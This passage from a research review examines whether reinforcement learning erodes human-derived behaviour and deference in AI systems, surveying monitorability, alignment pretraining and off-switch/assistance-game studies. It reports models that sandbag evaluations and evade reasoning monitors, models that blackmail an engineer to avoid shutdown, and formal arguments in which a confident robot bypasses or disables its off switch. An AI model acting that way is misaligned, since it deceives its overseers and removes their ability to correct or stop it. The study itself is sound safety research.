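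Part of the dispute may be about what counts as new. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the original model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 256 attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raised its success at each step to 95%, it would complete the full proof 36% of the time. The model could then do something it almost never did before, although it had learned every individual step in pretraining.

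### Forgetting on unrelated tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training on a new task damaged a language model's other abilities. They trained a model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks that included general knowledge, common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the model at its new task but hardly changed its benchmark scores, even without a KL penalty. Supervised training that achieved the same improvement caused much more forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics.

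They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it tends to find a solution that was already fairly likely under the original model. The answers in supervised training come from elsewhere and may be very unlike what the model would have written. In the language-model experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% in the small image-recognition experiment. In the smaller experiment, supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the choice of answers than on the algorithm.

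This is encouraging for the recorded-play route, but VPT's agent apparently forgot human skills when it had no KL penalty. Both results may hold because they concern different skills. VPT's agent needed skills that it had rarely used so far, and losing such skills would hardly affect a benchmark score. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 1% to zero, its average accuracy on that problem drops by only one percentage point, while its pass@256, the chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, drops by 92 points. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not easily run reinforcement learning on language models until it converged, so a longer run might cause more forgetting.

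Longer runs may also protect the human prior less. DeepSeek's training included a KL penalty, but *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. They did so because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and they wanted to leave it room to explore. This penalty, like the similar one in TStarBot-X, only slows the loss of a human prior.

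### Reasoning in two languages

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. They skipped the usual supervised stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reward didn't depend on the style of its reasoning, which was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

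Mixing languages was only a partial departure from human writing. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests the mixing may have arisen because the pretraining text was mostly in Chinese and English. The model kept both languages but stopped following the convention of writing in one at a time. We can't tell whether switching between them helped it reason or just did no harm.

For DeepSeek-R1, the team deliberately restored the convention. Human annotators rewrote examples of the model's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. The team trained the original model on thousands of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. After another round of supervised training, a final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

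The table shows how three test scores changed during training. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows written instructions, and DROP tests reading comprehension with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | AIME | IF-Eval | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 89.1 |
| After training on rewritten reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 89.8 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 91.1 |
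| After more supervised training | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, after final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.2 |

The model trained only on the rewritten examples scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions. This is some evidence that a model can remain steerable after reinforcement learning aimed at something else, though IF-Eval contains no instructions that conflict with what the reward encouraged.

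The finished model's humanlike voice is not evidence that the human prior survived reinforcement learning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I" because its developers thought users would find this more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* says that this style mainly reflects the team's design choices and warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

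### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers check a model's written reasoning, often with the help of another model, for signs that it is about to do something harmful. This works only if the reasoning is legible and includes what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes avoided detection in sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes the decrease as "substantial".

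OpenAI's summary gives no cause for the decrease, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gradually removing the human style of reasoning. The problem is also different from R1-Zero's, whose reasoning was hard to read, whereas Astra's can leave out what a monitor is looking for. A model could do this in ordinary English, just as people leave incriminating details out of what they write. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded messages in normal-looking text.

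OpenAI says it also changed the pretraining data and the way it graded answers during reinforcement learning to make Astra better aligned. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several experts Fortune consulted were worried mainly that other companies would take the design further, not that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

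### Values from text about AI

People have written a lot about AI systems that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. A language model trained on this text might learn that AIs behave this way and do the same when it plays the part of one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed mainly in their training text about AI.

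One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between two actions. The misaligned action might, for instance, help the AI avoid being shut down. They had written the artificial documents around the scenarios in one set of questions, which came mainly from articles, but not around those in a second set based on textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

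| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most important. The model did just as well on the textbook questions, so it had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

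All four models then went through the same supervised training, followed by training on pairs of answers in which one was better. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The effect of the good examples therefore lasted, but the model that had read the bad examples also ended up better behaved than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training.

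Adding documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of the original training gave most of the benefit without thousands of hours of special pretraining. The finished model had a misalignment rate of 15%, compared with 13% when the documents were present throughout. But Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their models were also too small for realistic tasks, so the results measure which of two actions a model chooses, not what it would do over a long task.

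### Values under reinforcement learning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar effect through reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened because safety training had consisted mainly of ordinary conversations, so a model acting on its own with software tools fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In a related test, misbehaviour was more common when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If they are right, an unwanted human prior survived full commercial training and reappeared where that training had left a gap.

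The researchers responded by training models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers then put four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the documents, through reinforcement learning and tested them during the run. The benefit of the documents lasted, and the models continued to improve.

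However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The result doesn't show whether the values would last through a long training run that rewarded only correct code. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, designed a harder test in which models chose a crew for a trading voyage. They first trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, models trained on the charter documents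 followed the charter 90% of the time, and models trained on the profit documents chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time.

This influence was fragile. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter's rules only 13% of the time. Its outputs still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

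Reinforcement learning weakened the influence even without conflicting examples. In a separate experiment with another model, reading about the charter raised the rate at which the model followed it by 34 percentage points after supervised training, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, reading about the charter gave it a moderate advantage that shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

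The weak result without reasoning is surprising because the reward favoured neither motive, and in theory the prior should decide between two policies that earn the same reward. The policies may not have earned the same reward in practice. A model that answers immediately may find the lowest price more reliably than it can apply seven rules, so looking for the lowest price would earn more reward during training. Baines and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, training could favour a shortcut over a human value simply because the shortcut is easier to apply and usually gives the same answer.

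### Why released models are hard to interpret

Experiments like these are necessary because too many things change between released models to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. If a new model behaves less like a person than the last one, the cause could be longer reinforcement learning, different pretraining text, a new architecture or a change in what the developers rewarded. For Astra, at least three of these reportedly changed. However, Baines and colleagues warn that their own methods may not match those of leading companies, which publish few details about their reinforcement learning.

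A humanlike trait is no easier to trace. It may be left over from pretraining, or developers may have added it later, as DeepSeek did with its model's conversational reasoning. It may also have come from people only indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in the model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model was partly imitating another AI's version of human writing.

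### Whether models still copy examples

None of the projects above directly tested how well a model imitates examples in its prompt before and after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues left examples out of their prompts to keep them from affecting the comparison. DeepSeek's model improved slightly on DROP, a reading test, after reinforcement learning on reasoning, from 89.8 to 91.1, with three examples in the prompt both times. But a model can do well on a reading test without using the examples, and DeepSeek didn't publish scores for the test without them.

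The tests with reversed and arbitrary labels would be more informative if researchers repeated them on copies of a model saved during one long run of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

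## Copying human behaviour versus deferring to humans

An agent can inherit three different things from people: human behaviours, such as smelting ore the way players do; a habit of learning from humans, such as watching a demonstrator to find out the order of the spheres; and deference, which matters only when the human and the agent disagree. An agent can copy without deferring. For example, a language model that copies every example in its prompt might still carry on when its user tells it to stop.

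An agent can inherit human behaviour, learn from others or accept being overruled without doing the other two. VPT's agent inherited human behaviours but could take neither demonstrations nor instructions. The learner in Borsa and colleagues' maze only learned from another, watching its teacher in order to take the other fruit, and an agent could treat a person in the same way. An agent can also accept being overruled without having copied anyone. For example, a robot trained entirely by self-play may have a rule that makes it stop when someone presses a button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents of this kind. An interruption forces the agent to change its behaviour, but if interruptions are not too frequent, some learning algorithms still reach the policy they would have reached without them.

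### Assistance games

In an assistance game, deference is meant to follow from the agent's objective, without a special rule. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

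This differs from copying. A robot trained to copy someone who drinks coffee every morning would learn to drink coffee, but, in the paper's words, "we don't want the robot to want coffee". The robot should conclude that the person wants coffee and bring some.

Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From this the robot could tell only that the human prefers paperclips, so it would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead made one of each, worth 1, the robot could infer that the two are almost equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items would be worth 0.04 less, but the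 robot's would be worth 3.2 more. Recordings of people pursuing their own goals, such as AlphaStar's replays of people trying to win, contain little teaching of this kind.

### When it pays to wait for a person

The off-switch game is an assistance game with one decision. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

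Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10 on average. If the robot waits, a person allows or vetoes the action and makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Waiting is therefore worth

10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10p − 10ε.

This is more than acting is worth only while 1 − p > ε, so the robot must be more likely to be wrong than the person is. (Waiting must also beat switching off, which requires p > ε.) At p = 0.6, the robot should wait as long as the person's error rate is below 0.4. The values for a person who is wrong 10% of the time are as follows:

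| Robot's confidence, p | Acting at once | Waiting | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.01 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is never worse than the alternatives. If the person is fallible, the robot stops waiting once its confidence in its own judgement exceeds the person's reliability, even if the person's judgement is no worse than before. At that point the robot expects to lose more from the person's mistakes than it would gain from their corrections.

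Sometimes this is what we want. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But p is the robot's own estimate, and it may be wrong. Suppose the robot is 95% confident about actions that are good only 60% of the time. It will act at once, and the person will get 2 on average instead of the 5 they would get if it waited. If its confidence had been justified, waiting would have lowered the average by only 0.5. A designer who can't check the robot's confidence may therefore want it to wait more often than it would by its own calculation.

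The threshold for p also depends on the size of the possible loss. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, a robot with the same overseer should wait until p reached about 0.989.

### Obedience declines as the robot learns

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. At each step, the person orders one of ten actions, usually but not always a good one, and the robot decides whether to comply. The researchers measured obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order.

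The robot's obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It did better than a robot that always obeyed, and in the long run its advantage was largest with people who gave the worst orders. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports a similar loss of obedience in a model with two robots and an imperfect human supervisor. As the robots became certain of what the human wanted, they stopped accepting supervision.

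The main objection to relying on uncertainty to keep an agent deferring to people is that it can learn all it can from them and then have no further reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that a robot could stop deferring sooner by disabling its switch, learning what people want from some other source, and only then deciding what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference then depends on where the robot can get information as well as on how uncertain it is.

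An agent that is wrongly certain about what we want will behave just like one that really knows. This is a problem for the reply that an agent with that knowledge doesn't need to defer. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an online post, describes an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI attributes the request to a bias against admitting their plain tastes, so the correction can't change its belief.

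A person can also make mistakes through lack of information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an AI with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal. In the example above, missing information would raise ε. They also find that limited communication between the two can even make the AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The proof would not cover an agent that sees much less than its overseer, or an overseer who panics.

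### When the robot's model is wrong

Uncertainty about what people want helps only if the robot considers the true answer possible. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more. Milli and colleagues then had the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether its model could explain them. If it couldn't, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

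*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make an off switch ineffective. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on θ, with each value of θ equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot assign the disaster a value of +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, so 5% of games end in disaster. These disasters lower the average score by 2.5 points per game, which is more than the maximum gain of 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot assigns a higher expected value to ignoring it. Learning more about θ doesn't help either, because the error is in how the robot uses θ.

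If the designers instead force the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 point in 90% of games and nothing in the rest. However, a faulty robot will take a route without an off switch if that route reaches its goal. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

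Milli and colleagues' ten-order check would catch some errors but not all. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It would predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then keep choosing the bad action, so it would never shut down if shutting down were the good action.

### Deference as a goal in itself

Another approach gives the agent a reason to accept correction that doesn't depend on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives in a strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives. A robot that ranked waiting for approval first would wait however confident it was, without comparing 8.5 with 9 in the table above. This is safer if its confidence is misplaced, but worse if the person with the switch has poor judgement, as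 a toddler would.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead alters an existing goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. In two small grid worlds, agents trained on the altered goal accepted updates properly, while agents given standard training did not. In one of the two, giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well. The researchers also told language models to pursue an altered goal while writing code, and the models resisted correction much less than with the original goal. But these models were following a prompt, so the result doesn't show that the disposition would survive further training.

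Carey's examples show how hard it is to set such rewards. If the reward for shutting down is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the person gains nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have received by continuing, the robot will still avoid the switch when avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

Learned deference may also generalise badly, as other learned behaviour can. An agent that has only ever received corrections from its owner might learn to accept them from anyone.

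### Is following a demonstrator deference?

The sphere agent that could find the order by itself stopped consulting its demonstrator, while MEDAL-ADR followed an anti-expert and kept losing points. Neither result is strong evidence about deference, though the first agent may look disobedient and the second deferential.

The independent agent had stopped using information it no longer needed. The bot never tried to correct it, and both benefited from the same order, so the run can't show what the agent would have done if the two had disagreed.

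The agent gave up reward by following the anti-expert, but it had hardly any judgement of its own to set aside, since it couldn't find the correct order alone. It also followed any partner, and a household robot that obeyed even burglars would not count as deferential. The strongest evidence for deference is that the agent once abandoned a circuit that was earning it points when the bot switched to a wrong one. However, its training had never distinguished a partner with the right to decide from one who happened to know the answer.

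An experiment to detect deference would need an agent that can find the order alone. Researchers could make one figure the overseer, marked by its colour, and have it lead the agent round a circuit that the agent has already learned is wrong. A stranger would do the same in other episodes. Three kinds of agent should then behave differently:

| Agent | Overseer contradicts what it knows | Stranger contradicts what it knows | Stranger shows an order it doesn't know |
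|---|---|---|---|
| Copies anyone | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Copies for information | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| Defers to its overseer | Follows | Doesn't follow | May follow |

The researchers should also vary the overseer's error rate and the penalty for following. An agent that follows only while 1 − p > ε is using the overseer as a source of information, whereas one that follows regardless is disposed to defer. Some kinds of disagreement should appear only in the test. If training had rewarded the agent for following the overseer round wrong circuits, following would be just another way to score. It would be more informative to test whether the agent also stopped on command when stopping lowered its score. SIMA 2's training rewarded it for following instructions, so its success at following them doesn't show whether it is disposed to defer.

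### An assistant that has to infer the goal

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both earn a point whenever either correctly places or breaks a block, and lose one for a mistake.

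The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, so they recorded 18 building sessions with five people, cloned their behaviour, and added planning to make the clone build about as fast as people do. Human data therefore influenced the assistant through its simulated partner, as it did for Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked agent.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed because the assistant's early guesses about the house were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing, much as the solo sphere agent learned to avoid spheres. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach it to stop the person from building. In their algorithm, AssistanceZero, a network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a separate tree search uses these predictions to choose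 the assistant's actions.

They compared it with two assistants that had learned by imitation. One learned to predict a simulated builder's actions from 10,000 sessions without seeing the blueprint. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. With the simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
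|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty about the goal, because the imitators had no reinforcement learning and the fine-tuned one had very few examples of a person assisting. The researchers left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step for language models, because people would find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The standard algorithm's failure in the same game also suggests that much of the advantage comes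 from prediction and planning.

The assistant responded well to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Assistance games are meant to produce this behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the assistant would defer in a disagreement, because the correction showed it what the person wanted and it earned points by acting on that. The study didn't test an assistant that was confident in the wrong blueprint, or give the person an off switch.

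*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model assistants that must decide when to ask a question. Reading and answering questions takes effort, so the assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth that effort. In the experiments, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user it helps. This is a fairer test than giving it a perfect model, because deference fails most easily when an agent is wrong about people.

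### Taking on a caregiver's values

An assistance-game agent keeps trying to find out what a person wants. An agent can instead adopt a person's values and keep acting on them without the person. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this in *Value Internalization* with a simulated caregiver that gave rewards but no demonstrations. An agent moved around a small grid, losing 0.045 in reward for each step forward and receiving 0.4 from the caregiver whenever it reached a green square.

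The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent kept learning, but it now only lost points for walking, and it soon stopped going to the square. Another agent had trained a second network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and used the predictions as its own reward once the caregiver left. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed. It also continued to learn in grids with five obstacles after training with one. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent only when another player reached the green square. The agent had to move a boulder out of that player's way first, and it kept doing this after the caregiver left.

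The stored values could be wrong, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct the agent. When the researchers trained the reward network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that earned predicted reward, and it reached the square less often.

The agent's total reward is

U = R_e + P · R_s + (1 − P) · R_i,

where R_e is the cost of moving, R_s the caregiver's reward, R_i the predicted reward, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. A returning caregiver's rewards would therefore replace the stored ones. If the caregiver now wanted the agent to go to a blue square, the agent could learn to do so, but only through more trial and error. It has no way of taking an instruction or a veto within an episode. Internalising the reward made the caregiver's values last without making the agent any more deferential.
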